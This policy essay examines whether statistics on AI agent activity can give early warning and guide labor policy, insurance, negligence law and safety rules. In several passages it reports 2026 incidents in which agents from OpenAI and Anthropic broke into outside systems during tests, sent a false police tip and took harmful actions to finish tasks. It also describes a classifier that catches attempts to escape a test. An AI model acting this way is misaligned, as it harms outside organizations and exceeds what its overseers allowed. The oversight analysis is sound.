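Graciela Kaminsky and Carmen Reinhart helped develop the noise-to-signal ratio, which divides the share of calm months with a false alarm by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct signal. A perfect indicator scores 0, and random signals score about 1.

Suppose a regulator follows ten AI companies for two years, which gives 240 company-months. Of these, 40 fall in the three months before a serious incident. An indicator gives a signal in 20 of those 40 months and in 30 of the other 200. Its noise-to-signal ratio is 15% divided by 50%, or 0.3. That is much better than chance, yet 30 of its 50 signals are false alarms. A regulator could reasonably use it to decide which companies to question, but not as grounds for shutting down their tests.

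Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998) tested indicators on data from 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. The real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods are compared with other countries', had the best noise-to-signal ratio, at 0.19. Its first signal came 17 months before a crisis on average, but it gave no signal before 43% of crises. Exports missed only 15% of crises but had a worse ratio, at 0.42. Imports had a ratio above 1, which is worse than random signals would produce.

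These results came from thresholds that the researchers had fitted to past crises. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how well the method would have warned of the 1997 Asian crisis and found its forecasts somewhat informative but unreliable.

The best-known indicator for banking crises is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of private debt to GDP is above its long-run trend. Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability*, found that a gap of four percentage points preceded nearly 80% of crises, with false alarms about 18% of the time. International banking rules now use the gap as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, concluded that the gap works well for this purpose, but that faster market signals work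 better for deciding when to let banks use that capital.

Measuring the gap from a trend keeps ordinary growth from counting as a signal. Agent activity may reach a new high almost every month. A regulator that treated each new high as a signal would never miss an incident, but it would also have a false alarm in every calm month, giving a ratio of 1. For the same reason, the tripling of AI traffic in 2025 is weak evidence of a warning.

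Trends can be unreliable too. In *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) found that later revisions to the gap between the US credit-to-GDP ratio and its trend were as large as the gap itself, mainly because newer data changed the estimated trend. The US credit series covers decades, while most series on agents cover a year or two.

There are also too few incidents to test an indicator well. An indicator that gave a signal before four out of five incidents could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. The 2026 incidents may count as even fewer independent events than the table suggests, because several probably involved related OpenAI models. Successful warnings would also distort the data, since an incident that a regulator prevents looks like a false alarm. No agent activity statistic is yet a proven early-warning indicator.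 Governments could still start collecting candidate statistics and write down the thresholds in advance, so that nobody can adjust them later to fit what happened.

### Slow figures for slow decisions

Advocates can reply that governments make many decisions slowly. If a regulator needs 18 months to hire and train inspectors, cutting the age of its figures from 3.5 months to one reduces the total delay only from 21.5 months to 19. Checking the figures properly would probably be worth the extra 2.5 months.

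Slow decisions have to allow for growth. If activity doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow 32-fold while a regulator spent 18 months hiring inspectors. Even an up-to-date figure would be a poor guide to how many it needed. The growth rate would help more, and the regulator can estimate it from several older figures produced by the same method.

This reply is weaker if little time is left to act. Pistillo and colleagues note that leading AI companies expect agents to run AI research and development without people by 2027 or 2028. An 18-month program that begins in December 2026 would finish in mid-2028. If the companies are right, that could be after the change it was meant to prepare for.

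No public statistic could come out fast enough to stop a break-in that takes a day, so stopping one depends on the companies' own controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Statistics can help afterward by showing how often such controls work.

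### Incident reports as the alarm

Another reply is that incident reports can give early warning while statistics provide the background. The best evidence is what followed OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. Anthropic began its own review on July 23, identified all three of its incidents on July 24, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. According to Axios, Meta also reported in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems. Similarly, in finance, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart found that a banking crisis was one of the better predictors of a currency crisis.

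But incident reports in 2026 typically came out about 100 days after the first known activity. A quarterly average published two months after the quarter ended would have been about as old at release.

The delays had different causes. Anthropic noticed the false police tip only after 72 of the 83 days had passed. OpenAI knew about the wikis for weeks and said nothing. A legal duty to report incidents could shorten a delay like OpenAI's, but only better detection would have revealed the police tip much sooner. In September, OpenAI said that it was working on a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext.

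Early reports may also need correcting. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After investigating further, it identified two recurring problems in the models, which disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Others should therefore check their own systems as soon as they see an early report, but policymakers should wait for a fuller investigation before writing rules to address the cause.

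Unlike an alarm, statistics can show how often break-ins happen. Anthropic reported how many runs it reviewed and how many had a break-in, which gives a rate of about one in 23,500. If other companies published the same two numbers every quarter, a regulator could see whether break-ins were becoming more common or companies were just looking harder.

### Faster counts from websites and public agencies

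Websites can count agents' visits without waiting for reports from AI companies. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AGI Agent* shows how many requests a shopping and productivity agent made over a period the reader selects. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can recognize this agent because the agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key.

Many agents do not identify themselves. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) warns that some AI browsers look just like human visitors in a website's logs. The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, spotted suspicious visits to its own site. Over 13 hours, requests from 14 internet addresses covered only dates that had material available, in random order, and were labeled as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. A typical crawler would have tried every date. A pattern like this can be quick to detect, but someone has to look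 for it, and it doesn't prove that the visitor was an agent.

In several of the 2026 incidents, the agents also sent requests through other services. The Education Department's website would have received requests from a Portuguese archive rather than directly from the agents. The archive and urlquery.net were better placed to notice the surge, and a regulator could ask services like these for daily counts with little effort.

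Government agencies already count the applications, complaints and lawsuits they receive, which gives them another source of fast figures. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for signs that AI is driving these numbers up. They count a surge in the number or complexity of requests as flooding if AI agents cause it and it substantially strains a service. They define agents broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

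Schmitz and colleagues used language models to search 12 countries for cases of AI changing demand for a service, and people checked the results. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Out of 2,288 candidate services, they found 84 cases in 11 countries. Some German social courts, for example, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

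The study does not establish how much of any increase AI caused, and some of the series began to rise before ChatGPT was released in 2022. It also probably misses many cases, since it includes only those in which someone publicly blamed AI. In 87% of cases, the surge came from AI making legally sophisticated text easy to produce, and in almost all cases people handled the rest of the process themselves. These counts are therefore better evidence of AI's effects on public services than of unsupervised AI activity.

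Counting requests would also miss part of the problem. In 34 of the 84 cases, requests had become more complex without a recorded increase in their number. Some of the letters to German courts ran to over 4,000 pages. A court would have to track pages or staff hours as well as claims.

Schmitz and colleagues collected annual figures, but agencies could publish monthly ones. Suppose a court normally receives 1,000 claims a month, give or take 50. If claims begin to grow steadily at 55% a year, the monthly count will pass 1,100 in the third month, well outside the usual range. If the court instead published an annual total two months after the end of the year, the claims in it would be eight months old on average when it appeared.

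Early notice matters here because the fastest responses can be unfair. Governments can quickly introduce fees, limits on requests or in-person appointments, and Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most flooding. But these measures tend to deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills. Redesigning a service to handle more requests avoids this, though large projects can take years. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments had already made requests harder to submit. In 13 they had made small changes to the service, and in 21 they had introduced AI tools to help with the work.

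Agencies can also prepare without waiting for any figures. Schmitz and colleagues think the near-term risk is highest where a successful request is worth money and the difficulty of applying has kept demand down, as with court claims and tax returns. Redesigning a service is slow, so an agency can check now which of its services fit that description and start redesigning them before a surge arrives.

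## Using the figures in labor policy

Labor officials want to know which tasks AI agents are taking over, where, and how fast. Payroll and unemployment data count jobs and people, so they show a change only after it has affected someone's employment. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Senator Jim Banks complained that existing statistics "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Agent activity statistics could show earlier that agents are taking over tasks. They can't show whether an occupation will lose jobs as a result, because the same change can also create jobs.

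### From a delegated task to a job

Agents affect employment in three steps. First, a company hands a task to an agent. Its staff then produce more, or need fewer hours for the same output. Finally, the company changes its hiring, pay, or layoffs. Payroll data show only this last step. The unemployment rate shows only part of it, since it counts people who have no job and are looking for one.

Employers may never receive the time that agents save. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), one executive found that employees would not say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Colleagues can also lose the time that one person saves. Someone can send a long AI-written message in seconds that recipients may need more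 than ten minutes to understand. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic employees' Claude sessions that went into managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

Even if the employer does gain the time, it can sell more or move people to other work instead of cutting jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a product design team at Anthropic that used to write short pieces of text for the company's website. When AI took this over, the team moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude.

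The lost jobs may also be outside the company or the country. Nine of the 58 companies had reduced outsourcing, and Faisal (2026) says in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that offshore contractors are feeling the effects first. If agents replaced offshore contractors, American figures on agent activity would rise, but no American payroll series would show the loss.

### One occupation, two outcomes

Two hypothetical cities each have 1,000 travel planners who work 150 hours a month. A trip takes 15 hours to plan, so the planners in each city handle 10,000 trips a month. Agents then take over 40% of the work on every trip, and planners lower their fees.

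In the first city, most customers are companies that send staff only on necessary trips, so lower fees bring in little extra business. In the second, many families who used to plan their own holidays start paying a planner.

| | Either city before | Business-travel city after | Holiday city after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per month | 10,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 |
| Planner hours per trip | 15 | 9 | 9 |
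| Planner hours per month | 150,000 | 99,000 | 180,000 |
| Jobs for planners | 1,000 | 660 | 1,200 |
| Planner hours that agents replace per month | 0 | 66,000 | 120,000 |

The share of work that agents do rises from zero to 40% in both cities, but the holiday city gains 200 jobs while the other loses 340. The total volume of agent activity is an even worse guide, because agents do nearly twice as much work in the holiday city. An official who ranked the cities by volume would send help to the one that gained jobs.

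If agents take over a share *s* of the work on each trip, planner employment grows only if the number of trips grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *s*). Keeping every planner employed takes 67% more trips if agents do 40% of the work, and five times as many trips if they do 80%. An occupation could therefore gain jobs while agents do a modest part of the work and lose them later, so early job growth is weak evidence that the occupation is safe.

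Unemployment might barely rise even in the business-travel city. If 20% of planners leave each year for their own reasons and companies replace none of them, employment falls to 640 in two years without any layoffs. Those who lose out are the 200 or so newcomers companies would normally have hired each year. Some will find other work or stay in education. Others will look for a job but have no previous occupation to report, so a survey won't count them as unemployed travel planners.

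### What usage data can show

The Anthropic Economic Index is the best-known attempt to track which tasks people give to AI. The index, last updated in June 2026, covers Claude use in every US state and hundreds of occupations. It distinguishes automation, where people delegate a task to Claude, from augmentation, where they work on it with Claude. In the January edition's sample of 2 million conversations, AI was mostly helping people do their jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

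That split helps identify the first step of the chain, but neither half predicts what happens to jobs. A planner who works with Claude on every trip may handle twice as many, which could leave the company needing fewer planners, while one who delegates only the invoices may have more time for customers. The index also covers only one company's product, and Anthropic has already had to change how it collects the data.

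In March 2026, Anthropic used its usage data to score each occupation's exposure to AI. Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do much of its work or already does, which is a different sense from exposure in incident rates. Anthropic started with O\*NET's task lists for about 800 occupations and earlier estimates of which tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast. It counted a task as covered if it met that standard and people used Claude for it at work often enough. It gave fully automated use full weight and augmentation half weight, then averaged the tasks in each occupation, weighting them by how much of a worker's time they take.

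Suppose Claude does tasks that take up 30% of a travel planner's time and helps with tasks that take up another 40%. The planner's score is 30% plus half of 40%, or 50%. A job in which Claude helps with everything would also score 50%, as would one in which it does half the work alone and none of the rest. Employers might respond to these three cases very differently. Counting assisted work at half weight is a reasonable simplification, but it relies on an assumption about the effects on jobs that the usage data can't confirm.

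The scores show how far actual use lags behind what is possible. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had none. Anthropic found that for every ten percentage points of extra coverage, official US projections of job growth to 2034 were 0.6 points lower. This is a weak relationship between two ways of looking ahead, so it is little evidence of whether either is right.

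Usage data are most informative about how quickly work is changing. In a 2026 report on coding agents, Anthropic noted that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. A labor official could have learned from this that programming work was changing quickly, long before knowing what it meant for programmers' jobs.

### What payroll data and surveys show

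So far, unemployment data show no clear effect from AI. Anthropic's March study used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, to compare the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who had no exposure. The gap between their unemployment rates had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point. It would have picked up a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

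Payroll data on young workers look worse. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and occupation. According to Anthropic's summary, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 6% to 16%, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. Fortune (2025) gives the result as a 13% relative decline. A relative decline is measured against a comparison group, so if employment in that group grew by 10%, a 13% relative decline would mean an actual fall of about 4%.

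Anthropic found a similar pattern in the household survey when it looked at new jobs instead of unemployment. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower on average than in 2022, with no such drop for older workers. But the result was only just statistically significant, and surveys are prone to misrecording job changes. The monthly rates are also small. About 2% of young workers start a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point.

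Both studies suggest that hiring slowed, and because they use different data, the slowdown is more likely to be real. It is less certain that AI caused it. Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at the Mercatus Center, told the Senate hearing that part of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. Young people who were not hired into these jobs may have stayed where they were, found different work or gone back to school.

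A third study, Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), conflicts with both. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, combined the Economic Index with data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. They conclude that companies are using AI to hold down pay rather than to cut staff.

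The employment results may be compatible, because a drop among people in their early twenties can be too small to show up in a total for all ages. The wage result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's data. Edlich and Slok found the largest declines among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and no significant effect on top earners, but in Anthropic's data the most exposed workers earned 47% more than the unexposed. Edlich and Slok's method also can't separate AI's effect from that of anything else that happened after 2023 and affected highly exposed occupations more than others. The wage finding is a reason for policymakers to collect better pay data, but it does not yet establish that AI lowers wages.

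Official business surveys could help resolve this, but they collect too little information. The Census Bureau's survey of AI use counts businesses, not workers. If a town has nine shops with ten employees each and an insurer with 900, and only the insurer uses AI, then 10% of businesses use it but 91% of employees work for a business that does. The survey also doesn't show which tasks businesses give to agents.

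Palagashvili suggested linking businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages. Statisticians could then compare two similar insurers, one with agents and one without, and see which hired fewer people the following year. She also wants employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Neither change would need information from AI companies. Together they would probably be more useful for labor policy than a national count of agents, though they would still show effects only after the fact.

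### What companies say about their own hiring

The most detailed evidence on a single employer comes from an October 2026 study of Anthropic's workforce by Wilmers and colleagues, who suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. According to 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, the junior shares stayed at about a quarter in non-technical departments, where agents have changed the work less. In an April survey, around a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

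These figures are shares of a company that was growing very fast. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that Anthropic tripled in size within a year and that technical hiring kept increasing. Suppose a company grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 while the technical share of staff falls from 61% to 56%, as it did at Anthropic. If the junior share of technical staff falls from 21% to 14%, the number of junior technical employees still rises from 128 to about 235. The number of junior technical hires at Anthropic fell only if technical hiring less than tripled. The study is good evidence that the company's preferences changed, but it doesn't show that junior jobs there disappeared.

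Wilmers and colleagues also tested the link between agents and output. They compared 192 engineers who started using agents regularly with 74 who did not, and followed the same people over time. Engineers produced much more code after adopting agents, and the agents' code was no more likely than human code to be deleted or reversed. But the engineers chose when to adopt, and someone about to start a large coding project had more reason to try an agent and would have written more code anyway.

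Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic has not released the data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it as Anthropic prepared for an expected stock market listing. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from showing how much work they can do.

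Anthropic's interviews with its customers suggest that slower hiring extends beyond AI companies. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the 58 companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent took over the checking.

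Anthropic chose these companies for variety and they all use Claude, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the whole economy. But the interviews explain how young workers could have more trouble finding jobs while the unemployment rate stays flat. They also matter for designing any reporting law, because most of the reductions they describe involve jobs that companies never created.

### Bills that would make employers report

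The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act is the main US proposal for regular reports on AI and jobs. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in November 2025, and LegisTrack's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* lists his bill as in committee. A House version followed on June 19, 2026, according to Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). Neither bill appears to have advanced further by early December.

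The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. Employers would report the numbers of layoffs, hires, positions they decided not to refill, and people they were retraining, counting each only if it was "substantially due" to AI. The department would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end. It would have 180 days after the law passed to decide which private companies to include.

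The table compares the bill's categories with the ways companies have responded to AI.

| What a company does because of AI | Whether the bill would count it |
|---|---|
| Lays off employees whose work AI now does | Yes |
| Leaves a job empty after someone resigns | Yes |
| Grows without creating jobs it would once have needed | No |
| Cancels a contract with an offshore supplier | No |
| Raises pay more slowly | No |
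| Hires an experienced engineer instead of a junior one | Only if it counts as a hire due to AI, and without showing that a junior lost out |

The bill would therefore miss the response that Anthropic's customers described most often. The Labor Department could partly fix this, because the bill lets it ask for other relevant information. It might ask companies how many people they had planned to hire in each occupation and how many they hired. Plans are easy to change afterward, so the department would need to collect them in advance.

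Employers may also differ in how they attribute layoffs to AI agents. If weak sales and a new agent both contribute to 100 layoffs, one employer could honestly report 100 and another none. Reports would also be classified by industry but not necessarily by occupation or state. Without those details, officials could not tell which tasks had moved or where the affected people lived. Employers could provide both with little effort, since they already know their workers' job titles and locations.

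Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act, introduced in December 2025, would instead add questions to federal surveys about how workplaces use AI and which occupations it affects most. It would also have the Labor Department track how workers move between affected jobs. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. At the July hearing, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center supported the bill but asked for standard definitions, so that figures from different sources could be compared.

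The PREPARE Act would encourage, but not require, companies to share data on their adoption of AI. Neither bill would make AI companies report what their agents do. Combining the two bills would give officials better information about the last step of the chain, but information about the first step would still depend on voluntary publications like the Economic Index.

### Which decisions agent figures could improve

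Agent figures could help most with decisions about training. If they show that agents now compare most flights, a college can, without waiting for payroll data, stop teaching travel planners to do it. Figures by task would be enough for this, even if they came out a few months late. They would not be enough to decide how many planners to train, since in the invented example there could be 660 jobs or 1,200. For that, the college would need to know how many people employers were hiring and whether its recent graduates had found work.

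Employers may also need help training beginners. Ken Clark, who runs the workforce group EmployIndy, told the hearing that the greatest long-term risk is losing the career paths on which people gain experience. 虎嗅网 describes one response, in which law firms have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together so that the juniors still develop judgment. Agent figures could show in which occupations agents are taking over the simplest tasks fastest, and therefore where such schemes are worth trying first. Programs such as Senator Mark Kelly's proposed federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, announced in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, could use this information.

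A map of where people use agents could mislead officials who allocate regional aid. A bank in New York might use agents to replace the work of a call center in Ohio, so the activity would appear in New York while the job losses occurred in Ohio. Officials could instead combine national figures on tasks with local data on occupations. If agents were taking over customer service quickly, they could identify counties with large call centers and check payroll records there more often. They should wait for those records before spending much, because some of the counties may gain work.

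Unemployment insurance depends almost entirely on data about workers. Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The jobless rate is a sensible trigger because it measures the problem the benefits are meant to relieve. A trigger based on agent activity would have extended benefits in the holiday city, where jobs were increasing.

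But longer benefits would do little for young people who can't get hired, because unemployment insurance generally requires previous work. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's own measures for its staff, such as moving people to new roles, have the same gap. To help this group, officials need to track how many people in their early twenties start a first job, and in which occupations.

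Agent figures could still help officials decide when to prepare. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of economic growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in scenarios where growth is faster than ever before. The outcome depends on how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it, and agent statistics would help measure how widely it is used. If delegation were spreading quickly across many occupations, a state could update its claims system and hire staff early, while paying benefits only when people lost their jobs.

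## Using the figures in liability law and safety rules

Figures used in liability law and safety rules must meet a higher standard than those used in labor policy, because someone may have to pay damages or halt a project because of them. In liability law, agent activity statistics could help most with pricing insurance and least with proving that a particular company was careless. In safety rules, some existing figures are good enough to inform legislators, and better ones could help a regulator choose whom to inspect, but very few figures could support a binding limit.

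### Incident rates and the price of insurance

Suppose agents at a company called Alder cause 12 incidents in 2 million agent-hours, while agents at Birch cause 30 in 15 million. Birch has more incidents, but its rate is 2 per million agent-hours and Alder's is 6.

Insurers can use rates like these to set prices. If a business expects to run agents for 500,000 hours next year and an average incident costs $40,000, an insurer would expect three incidents and $120,000 in claims at Alder's rate, or one incident and $40,000 at Birch's. The insurer then adds its own costs and profit.

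The gap between Alder and Birch is too large to be due to chance alone. Allowing for chance, Alder's true rate is probably between 3 and 10 incidents per million hours, and Birch's between 1.3 and 2.9. But a small firm with one incident in 200,000 hours has a measured rate of 5 per million, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 28. An insurer can't set that firm's premium from its own record and has to use the average for similar firms. Public statistics could supply that average.

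The ranking also depends on how each company counts hours. If Birch includes time when its agents are waiting, and they wait 80% of the time as Claude sessions do at Anthropic, they worked for 3 million hours and its rate is 10 incidents per million hours. Better monitoring can also distort the comparison. If Alder notices three-quarters of its incidents and Birch notices a fifth, Alder actually had 16 incidents and Birch had 150, so Birch again has the higher rate. Planted-error tests would help an insurer correct for this.

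Even with identical counting rules, the two companies may do different work:

| Type of work | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 11 incidents in 1 million hours (11 per million) | 10 in 0.5 million (20 per million) |
| Document searches | 1 in 1 million (1 per million) | 20 in 14.5 million (1.4 per million) |
| All work | 12 in 2 million (6 per million) | 30 in 15 million (2 per million) |

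Alder has the lower rate in both kinds of work. Its overall rate is higher only because half of its agents' time goes into payments. An insurer that set premiums by the overall rate would penalize Alder for taking on riskier work, however carefully it did that work.

A rate also doesn't show whether incidents happen together. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about one a year and will almost never see more than five. If all the customers use the same AI model and one flaw would affect them all, the insurer could go for centuries without a claim and then receive 1,000 at once. The average rate is the same in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive the second.

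Insurers have said they worry most about a single AI failure that causes many losses at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*, that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the paper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Exposure figures would be much more useful to insurers if they showed which model the agents run on, because an insurer could then limit how many of its customers depend on any one model.

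### Evidence of what careful supervision looks like

In a negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards because the systems have no intentions of their own. On this view, courts should ask whether the people who build and use the systems took reasonable care to reduce the risk.

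Courts often treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable. Suppose an AI agent at a travel company pays $40,000 for a group booking on the wrong dates without anyone checking the payment first. If public figures showed that 90% of travel companies have a person approve payments above $10,000, the company would have to explain why it didn't. Without such figures, each side would probably hire an expert to describe normal practice from experience.

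A national average for all agent actions would be nearly useless here, because it mixes payments with timetable searches and describes other companies. Even the company's own review rate would not show whether it was careless with this payment, since it may have reviewed 95% of its payments and carelessly skipped this one, or reviewed only 10% and checked this one properly but still missed the error. The customer would need the company's own records and would have to show that a reasonable reviewer would have noticed the dates.

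Common practice can be careless. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugs that lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed storm warnings that could have led them to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Similarly, if statistics showed that 95% of companies let agents make large payments unsupervised, those companies might all be careless.

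Incident rates are more useful than common practice for deciding whether a precaution was worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose it costs a company $0.50 to have someone check an agent's payment, two payments in 1,000 go wrong, and each mistake costs $400. The expected loss is $0.80 per payment. If reviewers catch 75% of mistakes, each check prevents an average loss of $0.60, so skipping it looks careless whatever other companies do. If only one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, each check prevents an average loss of $0.30, and the company could reasonably skip it.

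The detection rate matters just as much in this calculation. If reviewers catch only half the mistakes, checking saves $0.40 in the riskier case, less than it costs. The company should then look for a better precaution, such as a one-day delay on large transfers. Noam Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that monitoring may not work well for AI agents, because they act very fast, on a huge scale, and for reasons people can't easily interpret. If Kolt is right, careful companies may rely more on spending caps and restricted permissions than on review. A court that had only review rates would mistake some of these companies for careless ones.

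Legislators can decide how much weight such evidence gets. California's SB 813 lets AI companies volunteer for an audit by a state-approved organization. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company. Agent figures could have the same status. A company with unusually thorough supervision could present its figures in court, but they would not protect it if it had been careless in the case at hand.

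### Notice that a harm was foreseeable

A company is usually liable for negligence only if it could have foreseen the general kind of harm that occurred, and public statistics can help show that it could. If a regulator reported in March that agents sent money to the wrong account in one of every 20,000 transfers, a bank whose agent made that mistake in June could hardly call it unforeseeable. Similarly, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, other AI companies could no longer argue that nobody expected agents to do this.

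For this purpose the figure has to be about the harm. The bank could not have learned about misdirected payments from a report that agent activity had doubled. The figure also has to be public before the harm occurs, but a quarterly average is typically several months old when it is published. A court may expect more of some defendants than others. A company that sells payment agents should follow the published error rates closely, while a small clinic that uses one to pay its bills might reasonably rely on the seller to pass on a warning.

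Liability for known risks gives companies a reason not to measure them. A company that tests its reviewers and finds that they miss 60% of planted errors has created evidence against itself. A court may hold that a careful company would have run the test, but many companies' lawyers will still advise against running it.

United States federal law addresses a similar problem in transport by barring people who sue over an accident from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence. A legislature could protect agent statistics in the same way, but this would also take useful evidence away from people with good claims. A narrower rule could keep a company's reported detection rate out of court while leaving the records of the incident available. The company would lose less by testing its reviewers, and the person it harmed could still find out what happened.

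### Three ways a figure can enter a safety rule

Legislators can use a figure as background when they decide whether a problem needs a law, and for this they need to know only its rough size and whether it is rising or falling. Anthropic's estimate that AI leads 26% of its research and development would justify a legislative hearing just as well if the true share were 15% or 40%. The company still needs to explain its method and use it consistently, so that changes in the figure reflect changes in the work.

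A regulator can also use a figure to trigger an inspection. The regulator must set a threshold in advance and receive a separate figure for each company while the activity is still going on. For example, a regulator might inspect any company where the share of research led by AI rises by more than ten percentage points in a quarter. If Anthropic's share grew steadily between February and August 2026, its growth would have exceeded that threshold in both quarters.

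A false alarm here leads to one unnecessary inspection, so a fairly unreliable figure may be good enough. The regulator should also inspect a few companies at random. If it inspected only companies above the threshold, it would never find out what was happening at those just below it, or whether the threshold was in the right place.

A binding limit needs much better data because a company that has obeyed the law can be penalized by mistake. Suppose a rule requires people to review at least half of all irreversible agent actions, and inspectors check compliance with a random sample of 400. A company that reviews 52% would fail about one time in five by chance, and one that reviews 48% would pass about as often. With a sample of 10,000, such mistakes would almost disappear, but the inspectors would have to sort 25 times as many actions. Inspectors and companies would also have to agree on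 what counts as a review.

The limit must also apply to something closely connected to the danger. A cap on the share of research that AI leads would be a poor choice. A company could stay below a 30% cap while agents ran its most dangerous project from end to end, and another could exceed it by letting agents format charts. Companies would also be rating their own work, probably with their own models.

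Computing power is easier to audit. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how much computing power agents can assign to experiments without human approval, and whether agents can access training runs and the tests companies use to evaluate new models. They cite an estimate that a company staffed by the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power of today's leading companies, would probably make less progress than those companies do. Limiting the computing power agents can use would therefore restrict what they could achieve, even if nobody noticed that their goals had gone wrong.

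Such a limit would have to cover agents that work together, because 200 agents that may each spend $5,000 without approval can spend $1 million as a group. A company can record these allowances and check them against its computing bills, so an inspector would not have to judge how independent any agent was. An allowance doesn't show what agents do with the computing power, but it is a more reliable basis for a binding limit than an automation level.

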